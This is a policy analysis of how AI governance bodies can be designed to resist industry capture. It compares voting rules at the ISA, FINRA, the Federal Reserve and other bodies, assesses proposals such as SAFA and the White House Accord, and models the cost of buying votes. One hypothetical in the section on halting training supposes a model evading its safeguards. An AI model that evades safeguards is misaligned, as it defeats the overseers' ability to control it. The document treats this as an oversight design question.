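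A chamber with a fixed share of the votes can't increase that share by recruiting members. If 500 more timber companies join the economic chamber, it still has a third of the votes, and each company's vote counts for less. But a company could try to gain influence in another chamber by financing friendly organisations that join it.

| Body | How it counts votes | Fewest votes that can block |
|---|---|---|
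| ISA Council, ordinary decision of substance | Two-thirds, and no chamber opposed | 3 of 36 |
| ISA Council, rejection of a recommended mining plan | Two-thirds, and a majority in every chamber | 2 of 36 |
| Gavi Board | Majority of all votes | 14 of 27 |
| ILO Governing Body | Majority of all votes | 28 of 56 |
| FSC members' assembly | Majority in every chamber | One-sixth of the weighted votes |

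A veto has not satisfied the FSC's environmental critics. Greenpeace International, a founding member, left in 2018 because it thought the FSC did not protect forests consistently. In *The Politics of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives* (2015), Sandra Moog, André Spicer and Steffen Böhm concluded that the FSC's inclusive procedures had done little to stop tropical deforestation. The environmental chamber could stop the FSC from weakening its standards, but companies that disliked them could choose rival labels with closer ties to industry.

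### Who sits on existing AI bodies

The EU's AI Act creates three bodies that give different groups a voice. None of them can veto the decisions of the European Commission, which enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models. One of them, the European Artificial Intelligence Board, has one representative from each of the 27 member states. The Commission's AI Office attends the Board's meetings but does not vote.

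Stakeholders sit on the Advisory Forum, which advises the Board and the Commission. The Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests and, among businesses, between small and large firms. The Commission appoints members for two years and can extend their terms to at most four. Five organisations have permanent seats: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity, and the standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Companies do much of the work in those standards bodies, so industry could have a larger presence on the forum than its own seats give it.

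The Commission can choose up to 60 experts for the Scientific Panel, all of whom must be independent of companies that provide AI systems or models. The panel can formally alert the AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert does not bind the Office, but it makes it harder to claim later that nobody noticed the risk.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may be a UN employee. Members must disclose conflicts of interest. The nationality limit means that any country can hold at most 5 per cent of the seats, so a leading state cannot fill the panel with its own scientists.

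The affiliation limit protects much less against developers as a group, because 20 companies with two employees each could fill all 40 seats within the limit. The Secretary-General's choice of candidates prevents this. A rule excluding people with ties to AI providers, like the one for the EU's Scientific Panel, would be a firmer safeguard, but it would also exclude many of the people who know the most advanced systems best.

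Balanced membership of one body does not stop another from hearing mainly from industry. The UN panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. In September 2026, the UN Security Council heard from the heads of AI companies about the dangers of AI. According to an article in IPS Journal, Bengio was the only speaker from outside industry apart from member states' representatives, and it was regrettable that nobody invited Ressa.

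### Proposals to give stakeholders votes

*The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, proposes a forum in which governments and AI companies would vote together. Companies above a certain level of computing power would be full members. Governments would have twice as many votes in total as the companies, to keep public interests dominant. Each government's share would depend on how many qualifying companies its country has, with a minimum of one vote. Academics and civil society would have only an advisory role.

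The two-to-one ratio may not stop the companies and a single government from outvoting all other governments. Suppose there are 20 companies: 12 American, five Chinese and one in each of three other countries. Another 15 member states have no qualifying company. The US government would have 22.9 per cent of all votes, because its 12 companies give it 12 of the 35 units that determine how governments share their two-thirds. The companies together would have 33.3 per cent. With the US government, they would have 56.2 per cent, enough to pass a proposal by simple majority even if every other government opposed it.

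A new American company would add to both the industry's American votes and the US government's share. A developer might also split itself into two qualifying companies to gain votes. SCSP worries that private funding would make the forum look captured, so it wants governments to pay most of the costs. But the voting formula would give industry a lot of influence even if it paid nothing. Counting governments and companies as separate chambers would stop companies from helping one government outvote the rest, but it would also give the industry a veto. Because the forum would issue only voluntary standards, an interest group would gain less by capturing it.

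*The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes that AI governance draw on the expertise of a much wider set of groups: technical practitioners, academics, democratic representatives, civil society, industry, affected communities and international partners. The groups' power would grow with the risk. They would be consulted on low-risk uses of AI, take part in structured deliberation on medium-risk uses, and share binding decisions on high-risk ones, with veto rights and access to appeals.

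If seven groups each had a veto, few proposals would pass unless the groups mostly agreed. If each group independently approved 90 per cent of proposals, only 48 per cent would pass (0.9⁷). At 80 per cent approval, 21 per cent would pass. Vetoes are safer for approving new systems than for restricting systems already in use, where deadlock benefits the developer. Industry could also control two vetoes in practice, its own and the technical practitioners', since many technical practitioners work for AI companies.

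*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes bodies that could veto the transfer or deployment of AI research, but not the research itself or its publication. The veto would have defined triggers, including credible military use, surveillance of marginalised groups and breaches of international law. The bodies would decide collectively, allow appeals and protect their members from retaliation. On a body that oversees surveillance, civil rights advocates and people from the communities under surveillance would have as much power as technical experts and ethicists.

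This veto is less useful to a developer than a veto over safety rules, because it can't remove a restriction. A developer that captured the body could still stop it from using the veto, or use the veto against a competitor. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge the risk of capture by hostile actors.

The paper's mathematical model offers little evidence that the design would work. It assumes that responsibility weakens as more organisations handle a piece of research. With six organisations and the default values, only about 13 per cent of responsibility is enforceable (0.95⁵ ÷ 6). A veto raises this to 100 per cent, but only because the model assumes that vetoes are perfectly enforceable.

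### Who defines the groups

Whoever writes the list of groups can decide many later votes in advance. For example, the founders of an AI body might create separate chambers for large developers, start-ups and chip makers, but put environmental groups, trade unions and consumer organisations in a single chamber. The industry would then have three vetoes, and the other three groups would share one.

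Measurable criteria leave less room for favouritism. To sit in the consumer chamber of the International Seabed Authority (ISA), a state must account for more than 2 per cent of world consumption or imports of the relevant metals. The ISA's secretariat prepares a list of states that appear to qualify for each group, and the Assembly must establish the lists before it elects the Council (International Seabed Authority, 2026). The European Commission has much more discretion over the Advisory Forum, because it appoints the members under a general duty to balance interests.

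But negotiators also choose the criteria, and an ISA member that qualifies for several groups must choose one to represent. Norway has a geographical seat in 2026, which belongs to no chamber because Norway is a developed state. In 2027 it will take over Italy's seat among the consumers, where it will need only two partners to block a decision.

The Assembly of the International Seabed Authority (ISA) has little say in who fills the first 18 Council seats, because the groups that hold them nominate exactly as many candidates as they have places. States therefore do most of the bargaining before the vote. In July 2026 the Assembly elected France and Germany to investor seats until 2030, on the understanding that France would lend its seat to the Netherlands in 2028 and Germany would do so in 2029 (International Seabed Authority, 2026). Sharing seats this way lets more states serve, but established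 members decide which ones.

Founders can reduce the problem by merging groups that would usually gain from the same decisions. This takes judgement because start-ups and large developers, for example, may both oppose licensing fees but disagree about a rule that only large developers can afford to follow.

### Whether a seat-holder speaks for the group

Nauru (Naoero in recent ISA documents) holds one of the six Council seats for developing states with special interests. It also sponsors the subsidiary of The Metals Company whose contract the Council extended in July 2026 and, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, spoke in favour of the Commission's recommendation. Nauru may well expect mining to benefit its people, but a seat meant for vulnerable states also gives a foreign mining company an ally on the Council. An AI developer could gain similar access to an AI governance body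 by investing in a small country that holds a reserved seat.

In the ILO, governments nominate worker and employer delegates in agreement with the most representative organisations in their country. This works badly where there are no free trade unions. China has one legal trade union federation, which the Communist Party leads, so China's worker delegate is not independent of the government. Anyone can challenge a delegate's credentials before a committee of the conference, but the committee can't create an independent union where none exists.

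Even an honest representative may not speak for everyone in the group. In June 2026, a Gavi committee recommended Mahima Datla for the seat held by vaccine makers from developing countries (Gavi, 2026). Datla heads Biological E, an Indian company that competes with others in that constituency. Similarly, an employee of the largest AI developer might represent smaller developers poorly. Giving a group several seats, or regularly rotating its seat among members, would make this less likely.

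Seats for governments raise a similar problem. According to the article in IPS Journal, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, brings together officials who have similar responsibilities. An AI body might not, because few countries have an AI ministry. One country might send a trade official and another a security official, and each country's seat would then represent only one part of its government.

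Representing affected communities may be harder still, because they often have no organisation that can choose a spokesperson. Sahoo and Chhawacharia admit that it is unclear how to identify community representatives and establish their legitimacy. Choosing public members at random would avoid self-appointed leaders but would give a community no way to replace someone who represents it badly.

### Whether fixed seats preserve old interests

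The ISA treaty reserves four seats for consumer states. It guarantees one to the state that had the largest economy when the Convention took effect in 1994, if that state wants it. This is the United States, which would keep the right even if China's economy overtook its own. The United States has never joined, and Italy has promised to give up its own seat if it does. Eligibility for the other consumer seats depends on the latest five years of statistics, so those seats can change hands as trade changes.

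Holders of fixed seats can also resist reform. Ten countries of "chief industrial importance" have permanent government seats on the ILO's Governing Body. In 1986, the ILO's members adopted an amendment that would abolish these seats, but it can't take effect unless at least five of the ten countries ratify it, and it was still not in force in 2024.

Gavi's donor seats adapt much faster, as they did in the case of the United States, but they depend on how much donors give. An AI body that gave seats to the companies with the most computing power would keep up with the industry in the same way, but those companies would always be the ones with the most to gain from capture.

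Founders could instead let the list of groups expire every five years and have an outside body, such as a court or an assembly of member states, write the next one. If the chambers had to approve the new list, each could veto any version that reduced its power. If an outside body wrote it, a group that had lost its importance could still argue for its seats but couldn't veto their removal.

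## Industry seats on the bodies that regulate industry

Many American regulators reserve seats for the industry they regulate, and plans from July 2026 could extend this practice to AI. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body to test the most capable models. He stopped running Google's AI efforts in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

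His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private self-regulatory organisation for brokerage firms. The firms fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

### From a federal plan to a private one

Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would choose the benchmarks that determine which models count as "frontier" and need testing. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

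Hassabis writes that the board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, but he doesn't say how many seats there would be or who would fill them. He doesn't mention seats for the leading developers, though Fortune (2026) presumes they would have some.

The open-source seats could give industry a majority, because some people who work on open models are academics or volunteers but others are employees of large companies. On a 15-seat board with five people from leading developers, four open-source representatives, five independent experts and a chief executive, industry would have nine votes if all four open-source representatives worked for AI companies.

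Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The SEC would oversee the new body, according to Fortune's account of the report. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, called this form of body reasonable but listed its independence first among five unresolved questions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, preferred a federal agency that from its first day could block a model's release, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

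The White House drafted an executive order. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), citing The Information's sources, reports that the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected publicly. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

The three companies now plan their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). SAFA would support outside testing of models, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. The candidates to lead it include former officials of both the Trump and Biden administrations, though the companies had not approached all of them when the article was published.

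SAFA would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need testing, but the companies have not settled who can join. Meta and most open-source developers would probably escape the first round of tests and come under SAFA's standards later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry, a favour that Stigler thought firms usually prefer over cash.

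### FINRA's public majority

FINRA's by-laws allow a board of 16 to 25 governors and require public governors to outnumber industry governors. One recent board had 22 seats, with 11 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive.

Brokerage firms elect seven of the ten industry governors, voting in classes based on how many registered staff they have:

- Small firms, with up to 150, elect three.
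- Mid-size firms, with 151 to 499, elect one.
- Large firms, with 500 or more, elect three.

Each firm has one vote within its class. About nine in ten firms are small, so without the classes small firms could elect all seven governors. The other three industry seats are for particular kinds of business, such as firms affiliated with insurers. The board appoints the governors for those three seats and all the public governors from candidates that a nominating committee recommends.

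If all 22 governors vote, a proposal needs 12 votes to pass. The ten industry governors need two allies to pass a proposal and one to block it. But if three public governors are absent, the ten industry governors are a majority of the 19 who remain. The by-laws allow this because a quorum requires only half of the public governors. An AI board could prevent it by requiring public members to outnumber industry members at each vote.

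The law that governs FINRA requires much less than FINRA's own by-laws. The Securities Exchange Act requires that member firms have fair representation in choosing the board, and that at least one director represent investors and the companies that issue securities. If Congress passed a similar law for an AI regulator, the public majority on its board would depend on by-laws that the board could ask its supervisor to change.

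FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), increased outside representation only after a scandal. NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never used odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. The gap between their buying and selling prices was therefore at least 25 cents a share, when it could have been 12.5 cents. The SEC concluded in 1996 that dealers had too much influence over NASD and that NASD had failed to police them. To settle with the SEC, NASD agreed to give at least half of its board seats to people from outside the industry.

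The size classes date from 2007, when NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA. The merger required new by-laws, under which small firms lost their power to outvote large ones in board elections. NASD offered each of its roughly 5,000 firms $35,000 if the merger went through, describing the money as a share of the expected savings, and the firms approved the by-laws. The payment may have been a fair division of savings, but it also rewarded firms for agreeing to a rule that reduced the voting power of most of them.

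### Whether public members drift towards the industry

Nguyen and colleagues mention a concern about "composition drift" at FINRA, in which changing conflicts of interest among public members pull the board away from the public's priorities. The paper offers no evidence that this has happened. Such evidence would have to show that public members who were independent when they joined later acquired ties to the industry or began to favour it. A board whose public members had such ties from the start has a different problem, which better selection could fix.

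FINRA's by-laws bar public governors from having a material business relationship with a broker, a dealer or a self-regulatory organisation. They also count people who worked for a brokerage firm as industry members for a year after they leave. After that, a former brokerage executive can become a public governor. Lawyers who represent investors against brokers have complained that the public governors include too few advocates for investors, though they object mostly to how the governors are selected.

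The by-laws deal fairly well with changes in a governor's formal affiliations. The board can remove a governor who no longer fits their seat's category if keeping that person would upset the required balance. Governors can serve at most two consecutive three-year terms. Neither rule would detect a public governor who had avoided business ties but had come to see problems as the industry does.

Company boards provide some indirect evidence. In *Zombie Boards* (2018), Sterling Huang and Gilles Hilary found that firms' performance rises with the average tenure of their outside directors up to a point and then declines. They suggest that directors learn on the job but eventually become too close to management. The study does not cover regulators, and other differences between firms could explain some of the pattern.

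A much clearer case occurred at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, one of 12 regional banks that supervise commercial banks for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its chair, Stephen Friedman, held a seat reserved for the public while also sitting on the board of Goldman Sachs and owning its shares. The rules allowed this because Goldman was an investment bank that the Federal Reserve did not supervise.

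In September 2008, Goldman became a bank holding company and came under Federal Reserve supervision. Friedman's job and investments had not changed, but the rules now disqualified him. The Federal Reserve gave him a temporary waiver, and he bought more Goldman shares while still chair. He resigned in May 2009 after the press reported the purchases.

This kind of drift could be common on an AI board. Hassabis wants the body to update its benchmarks regularly, so the list of companies it regulates would keep changing. A public member might own shares in a software company that had never trained a frontier model, and gain a conflict of interest when the company released one. The charter could require members to declare their interests again after every update, and could bar any member with a conflict from voting until they sold the shares that caused it.

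Friedman's case shows that an individual can lose their independence during a term. There is little evidence that a whole public majority has moved towards an industry in this way, at FINRA or elsewhere.

### How banks choose Federal Reserve directors

Each Reserve Bank has nine directors, three in each of three classes. The commercial banks that are members of the Federal Reserve System elect the class A directors, who represent those banks and are mostly bankers. Member banks also elect the class B directors, who represent the public and may not work for a bank. The Board of Governors, the federal agency that runs the system, appoints the class C directors, who also represent the public.

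Member banks vote in three groups according to their size, and each group elects one class A and one class B director. These groups, like FINRA's classes, stop small members from filling every elected seat. Member banks still choose six of the nine directors, though bankers hold only three of the seats.

Congress ordered a study of this system after the financial crisis. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, published it in October 2011. The GAO found that the system created an appearance of conflicts of interest, because some directors worked for or owned shares in institutions that borrowed from the Federal Reserve's emergency programmes. Senator Bernie Sanders's office counted 18 current and former directors in the report with ties to such institutions. One was Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, who was a director of the New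 York Reserve Bank when it agreed to lend about $29 billion to help his company buy Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank.

The Federal Reserve said that directors had no part in deciding who could borrow. The GAO did not show otherwise, but it criticised weak safeguards. Most Reserve Banks had no formal procedure for requesting a waiver like Friedman's, and the public could not easily find out what directors did. Reserve Banks also recruited mainly senior executives, so few directors came from consumer groups or labour. The GAO recommended that the banks recruit more widely, adopt a clear waiver procedure, and publish their by-laws and ethics policies.

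Later research found signs of favourable treatment. *Is the Fox Guarding the Henhouse?* (2019), by Ivan Lim, Jens Hagendorff and Seth Armitage, compared US banks that had an executive on a Reserve Bank board with banks that did not. The capital of banks with a seat responded less to the risks they took, as one would expect if supervisors were more lenient with them. The data don't include what supervisors said, and banks that win a seat may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure.

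Congress had already changed how Reserve Banks choose their presidents, who run the banks and help set interest rates. Before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, all nine directors voted on the appointment, and a candidate needed five votes. The six directors elected by member banks could therefore choose the president without support from class C. Since the Act, only the six class B and class C directors vote, so a majority is four votes.

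Dodd-Frank stopped bankers from voting on Reserve Bank presidents, but banks still have considerable influence over the choice because member banks elect three of the six directors who vote. Together, those three can block a candidate but can't appoint one on their own. The Board of Governors must also approve the appointment, as it had to before the Act.

Class A directors kept their seats and their votes on other business. An AI board could similarly let developers vote on matters such as the format of test reports, but not on the choice of chief executive or the benchmarks used to decide which models need testing. Developers could still share what they know before the other members voted on those matters.

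### Dentists, teeth whitening and antitrust law

American states license hundreds of occupations through boards, most of which consist mainly of people who practise the occupation. The Supreme Court examined one such board in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Six of its eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. Dental hygienists elected the seventh member, and the governor appointed the eighth, a consumer. A majority was five votes, so the dentists could decide any matter even if one of them disagreed.

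Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s. By 2003, salons, mall kiosks and other businesses were offering it for less. Dentists complained to the state dental board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. Eight of the ten board members during the period in dispute had earned substantial fees from whitening.

State law did not specify whether teeth whitening counted as dentistry. From 2006 the board nevertheless sent at least 47 letters telling other providers and manufacturers to stop, and many warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. It also urged malls to evict the whitening kiosks, and the other providers stopped offering the service.

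The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, challenged the board. The board replied that it was a state agency, and that antitrust law does not apply to a state's own decisions. The Supreme Court rejected this defence by six votes to three. It held that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises its decisions. The dissenting justices thought that a board created by state law was part of the state, whoever sat on it. They also complained that the majority had not explained how many practitioners amount to control.

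North Carolina's arrangement was typical. In *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017), the law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth counted 1,790 state licensing boards and found that the law required 1,515 of them, or 85 per cent, to have a majority of members active in the profession they regulated. This count does not show how the boards make decisions. *The Licensing Racket* (2025) provides stronger evidence of capture, although mainly from one state. Allensworth attended licensing board meetings in Tennessee over several years, and she describes boards that were strict with unlicensed competitors but often lenient with licensed professionals who had harmed people.

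The table compares the dental board with FINRA and the Reserve Banks. A rule based only on who holds the seats would not account for the influence banks have through elections.

| Decision | People who vote | Members from the industry | Members the industry elects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA board (22 seats) | 22 | 10 | 7 |
| Choice of a Reserve Bank president before 2010 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Choice of a Reserve Bank president since 2010 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
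| North Carolina dental board | 8 | 7 | 7 |

The Supreme Court's ruling concerned state boards, so it would not directly govern SAFA. But SAFA would have a similar problem, because competitors would set standards that could keep rivals out of the market, and no public agency would supervise them. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it, and that SAFA is unlikely to get an equivalent. SEC supervision did not prevent the Nasdaq scandal, but it did allow the government to investigate NASD and insist on a different board.

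### The case for industry seats

Supporters of industry seats argue that developers have knowledge the regulator needs. This is plausible for AI, since the people able to test frontier models increasingly work for private companies, according to Nguyen and colleagues. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that industry insiders doubt the federal testing centre has enough expertise or money. The insiders have an interest in saying so because they are building an alternative to it, but the shortage of qualified testers is probably real.

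Expertise is a clearer reason to include industry members in a board's discussions than to give them a vote. North Carolina's dentists knew more about dentistry than anyone else in the dispute, but the complaints that prompted the board's campaign were mostly about prices. A developer's engineers could advise an AI board and then leave before the vote.

Supporters also expect companies to follow rules more willingly if they helped to write them. FINRA is weak evidence for this, because federal law requires almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join it. A firm that FINRA expels loses that business, whether or not it thinks the board represents it fairly. SAFA would have no such power. Its founders already favour common standards, while Meta, whose chief executive opposes them, could stay out. Seats might persuade hesitant developers to join a voluntary body, but they are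 unlikely to persuade one that opposes common standards.

Speed is a better argument for letting an industry write its own technical rules. The three companies began meeting in July and could have a working body within months, while the federal plan stalled. But two other AI executives helped stall that plan, so the delay is partly evidence of industry influence over the government.

Although FINRA is private, most of its substantive rule changes need the SEC's approval, which can take up to 240 days after the SEC publishes a proposal. Hassabis suggests updating AI tests every quarter at first. If each update needed approval on FINRA's timetable, two newer versions could be ready before the first was approved. Congress could let the AI body change tests without approval and require approval only for the rules on who must take them and what happens after a failure. But a developer could then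 get easier rules by influencing the tests.

The case for industry votes is also weaker for an AI board than for FINRA because an AI board would regulate far fewer companies. FINRA regulates more than 3,000 firms, so most decisions about one firm have little effect on the governors' own businesses. There are only a few frontier developers. If five of them sat on the board and it had to decide whether one of them could release a model, that company would have a conflict of interest. The other four would be its direct competitors and could gain from a delay, much as North Carolina's dentists gained when the whitening kiosks closed.

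If every developer had to abstain from decisions on particular models, the industry seats would matter only for general policy. Developers would still have a say in the standards they have to meet. A large public majority would also become more important, because general policy determines which competitors need approval at all.

### The White House Accord and the task force

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Under the Accord, each company is to monitor its own models, hire an outside auditor and have a committee of its own board review its compliance. The Accord does not set up a joint board.

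The signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) later agreed on dates for some of these steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027.

A committee can be independent of a company's managers and still owe its position to the company's shareholders. Under the Accord, a company chooses the auditor, and its own directors judge the results. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that no public authority receives the auditors' reports. FINRA's industry governors at least have to persuade public governors, and the SEC can examine their decisions.

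The commitments are voluntary, but Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that such promises can still shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. The Accord also supports regular meetings at which the companies set safety standards, and Austin thinks this looks like a soft waiver of antitrust law. The administration could stop tolerating the meetings whenever the companies agreed to something it disliked, such as a slowdown.

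In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, made up entirely of federal officials, to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff (MeriTalk, *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*). Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group began work that month with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

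Keeping companies off the task force prevents them from voting on federal policy, but it gives the president control of every seat. Ferguson's position shows the danger, because he helps to shape policy towards several companies that signed the Accord while his agency is investigating them. The threat of enforcement could make the companies safer, or it could make them obey the president on matters unrelated to safety.

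Officials can also have ties to industry. Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael was chief business officer at Uber, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. These past jobs do not show that either man favours AI companies now. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Kupor has said auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify compliance. That power would be a stronger check than the Accord's if the government used it.

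The task force may still lead to a body like FINRA. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton could permit the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton oversaw FINRA as chair of the SEC during Trump's first term.

### California's SB 813

California's SB 813 took another approach to independence. As its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed it in early 2025, the bill would have allowed the state's attorney general to designate private organisations to certify AI models. Developers could then have used certification as a defence in some lawsuits over harm their models caused.

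That text did not reserve seats for the public or limit the number held by industry. The attorney general was to consider an applicant's independence from the AI industry before designating it, and could withdraw the designation if a later change compromised that independence. The attorney general could also make rules on conflicts of interest, including a duty to report on board members and donors.

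This approach can catch ties that a seat count misses, such as a public member whose employer depends on a developer's donations. It can also address a gradual loss of independence, because the organisation must remain independent after it starts work. But it relies heavily on the judgement of one elected official. A fixed public majority is cruder, but outsiders can check it by reading a list of names and employers.

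The 2025 text also allowed more than one certifying organisation. If developers could choose between them, an organisation with a fully independent board might still lose business to one with easier tests.

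## Splitting power between an executive and a council

A board's membership matters less if the board meets only a few times a year and someone else runs the organisation in between. Most international organisations divide power this way, as do companies with two-tier boards. A small executive, often under a single director, manages the staff and prepares decisions for a larger council. The two bodies do different jobs, unlike separate chambers, which all vote on the same question.

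Suppose the 15-seat board becomes a council and elects a five-person executive from outside its membership. The council needs eight votes to set general policy, and the executive needs three to apply that policy to particular AI systems. The charter must specify who appoints and dismisses the executive's members, who can put a question to a vote, who sees the information, and which body can overrule the other.

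### Electing the executive

If the council fills each executive seat by a separate majority vote, eight of its fifteen members can choose all five executives by agreeing on a slate. The other seven may be worse off than before the split, because they took part in every decision on the old board and now have no representative on the executive, which makes many of the decisions.

A proportional election would give the seven some seats. Under the single transferable vote, members rank the candidates, and votes that a candidate doesn't need pass to the next choice. Any three of the 15 members can guarantee themselves one of the five executive seats, because no more than five candidates can have three votes each. If eight members back one list and seven back another, the eight win three seats and the seven win two. Those two executives can read test results, question the staff and warn the council,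 but the other three can outvote them. The five developers could guarantee one executive by voting together, and two if they found an ally.

Proportional election therefore gives the minority information but not control. The council's majority still chooses three of the five executives, so they are unlikely to restrain it. The split adds a check only if the two bodies answer to different people. Arend Lijphart similarly argued that a second legislative chamber can change results only if it has the same authority as the first and a different composition (Brown and Garlick, 2023). For example, member states could elect the council while national science academies chose the executive. But if the council could overrule the executive on everything with eight votes, the academies' choice would add expertise without giving the executive a veto.

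The division of power also needs protection from the council's majority. *The Institutional Effect on Majority Rule Instability* (2017) mentions a common objection to relying on procedural rules, that a simple majority may be able to overturn them. The founders should therefore put the division in the charter and make the charter harder to amend than ordinary policy.

### Halting a training run

Suppose a developer's tests show that a model it is training is evading its safeguards. The rules require the developer to report this only to the executive's staff, so three executives who favour the developer could keep the report from the council. The charter could prevent this by requiring developers to send such reports to both bodies at once.

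How easily the developer can prevent a halt depends on who can propose one. If only the executive can, the developer needs just three executives to refuse. If any five council members can also force a council vote, the developer needs allies in both bodies.

Suppose that three executives vote to halt training for 14 days, effective immediately. When the council meets to review the halt, seven members support it, five oppose it and three are absent. Training resumes if eight votes are needed to confirm the halt, but stays stopped if eight are needed to overrule it. Developers will therefore care as much about which default applies as about who sits on the council.

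The developer can then appeal to a panel. Panel members who depend on the executive or the council for reappointment may hesitate to rule against it, so an outside body, such as a court, should choose them. The charter could limit the panel to checking whether the staff had the facts right and followed the procedure. If the panel could reassess the danger itself, it would become another body worth capturing, and probably the smallest one. The halt should also stay in force during the appeal. Otherwise the developer could finish training before the panel ruled, much as governments at the WTO escaped rulings by appealing to a body that could no longer hear appeals.

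### Madison on factions and separate branches

James Madison made the classic argument for dividing power in *The Federalist*, a series of essays supporting the US Constitution. In No. 10 (1787), he defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, whose shared passion or interest conflicts with other people's rights or the community's lasting interests. He thought a minority faction could obstruct the government but would be outvoted. He worried more about a majority faction, and his remedy was a large republic with so many competing interests that a majority would seldom share an oppressive aim.

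Madison's confidence that majorities can outvote minority factions is hard to reconcile with Olson's argument that small groups with large stakes organise most easily. Developers may also need only to obstruct a body that is supposed to restrain them.

In Federalist No. 51 (1788), Madison argued that members of each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing members of the others, so that each branch could act independently. Officials should also have the legal powers and personal motives to resist encroachment by other branches. He expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he wanted it divided into two houses with different methods of election. In another 1788 essay, quoted in *Reforming Legislatures* (Facchini and Testa, 2009), he argued that a second house makes it harder to betray the people because both houses would have to take part.

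An executive that the council elects fails Madison's test for appointments. His argument also assumes that officials' ambitions are tied to the power of their own branch. An executive member who hopes for a job at an AI company may gain more by giving up the executive's powers than by defending them.

### What a second organ does to the price of votes

Myerson and Diermeier (1999), in *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures*, study divided legislatures with a vote-buying model like Groseclose and Snyder's, in which a lobby makes its offers before its rival does. The hurdle factor is the amount the lobby must spend, as a multiple of its rival's budget. For a single organ of n members with a threshold of q votes, it is:

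hurdle factor = n / (n + 1 − q)

The 15-seat council, with a threshold of eight, has a hurdle factor of 15/8, so passing a proposal against a rival with $24 million costs $45 million, as before. If the five-person executive must also approve the proposal, its factor of 5/3 adds $40 million. *Sequential Legislative Lobbying* (Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets, 2009) shows that when several organs must all agree, a lobby that wants a proposal to pass has to add up their hurdle factors, while a lobby that wants to block it only has to win in the cheapest organ.

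| Who must approve | Price of passing a proposal | Price of blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| Council, 8 of 15 | $45 million | $45 million |
| Council, 10 of 15 | $60 million | $36 million |
| Council, 8 of 15, and executive, 3 of 5 | $85 million | $40 million |

On these figures, the split almost doubles the price of control and slightly lowers the price of blocking. The protection is weaker if the executives also sit on the council, because the lobby could then use the same five people in both bodies. The price of passing a proposal would fall from $85 million to $70 million.

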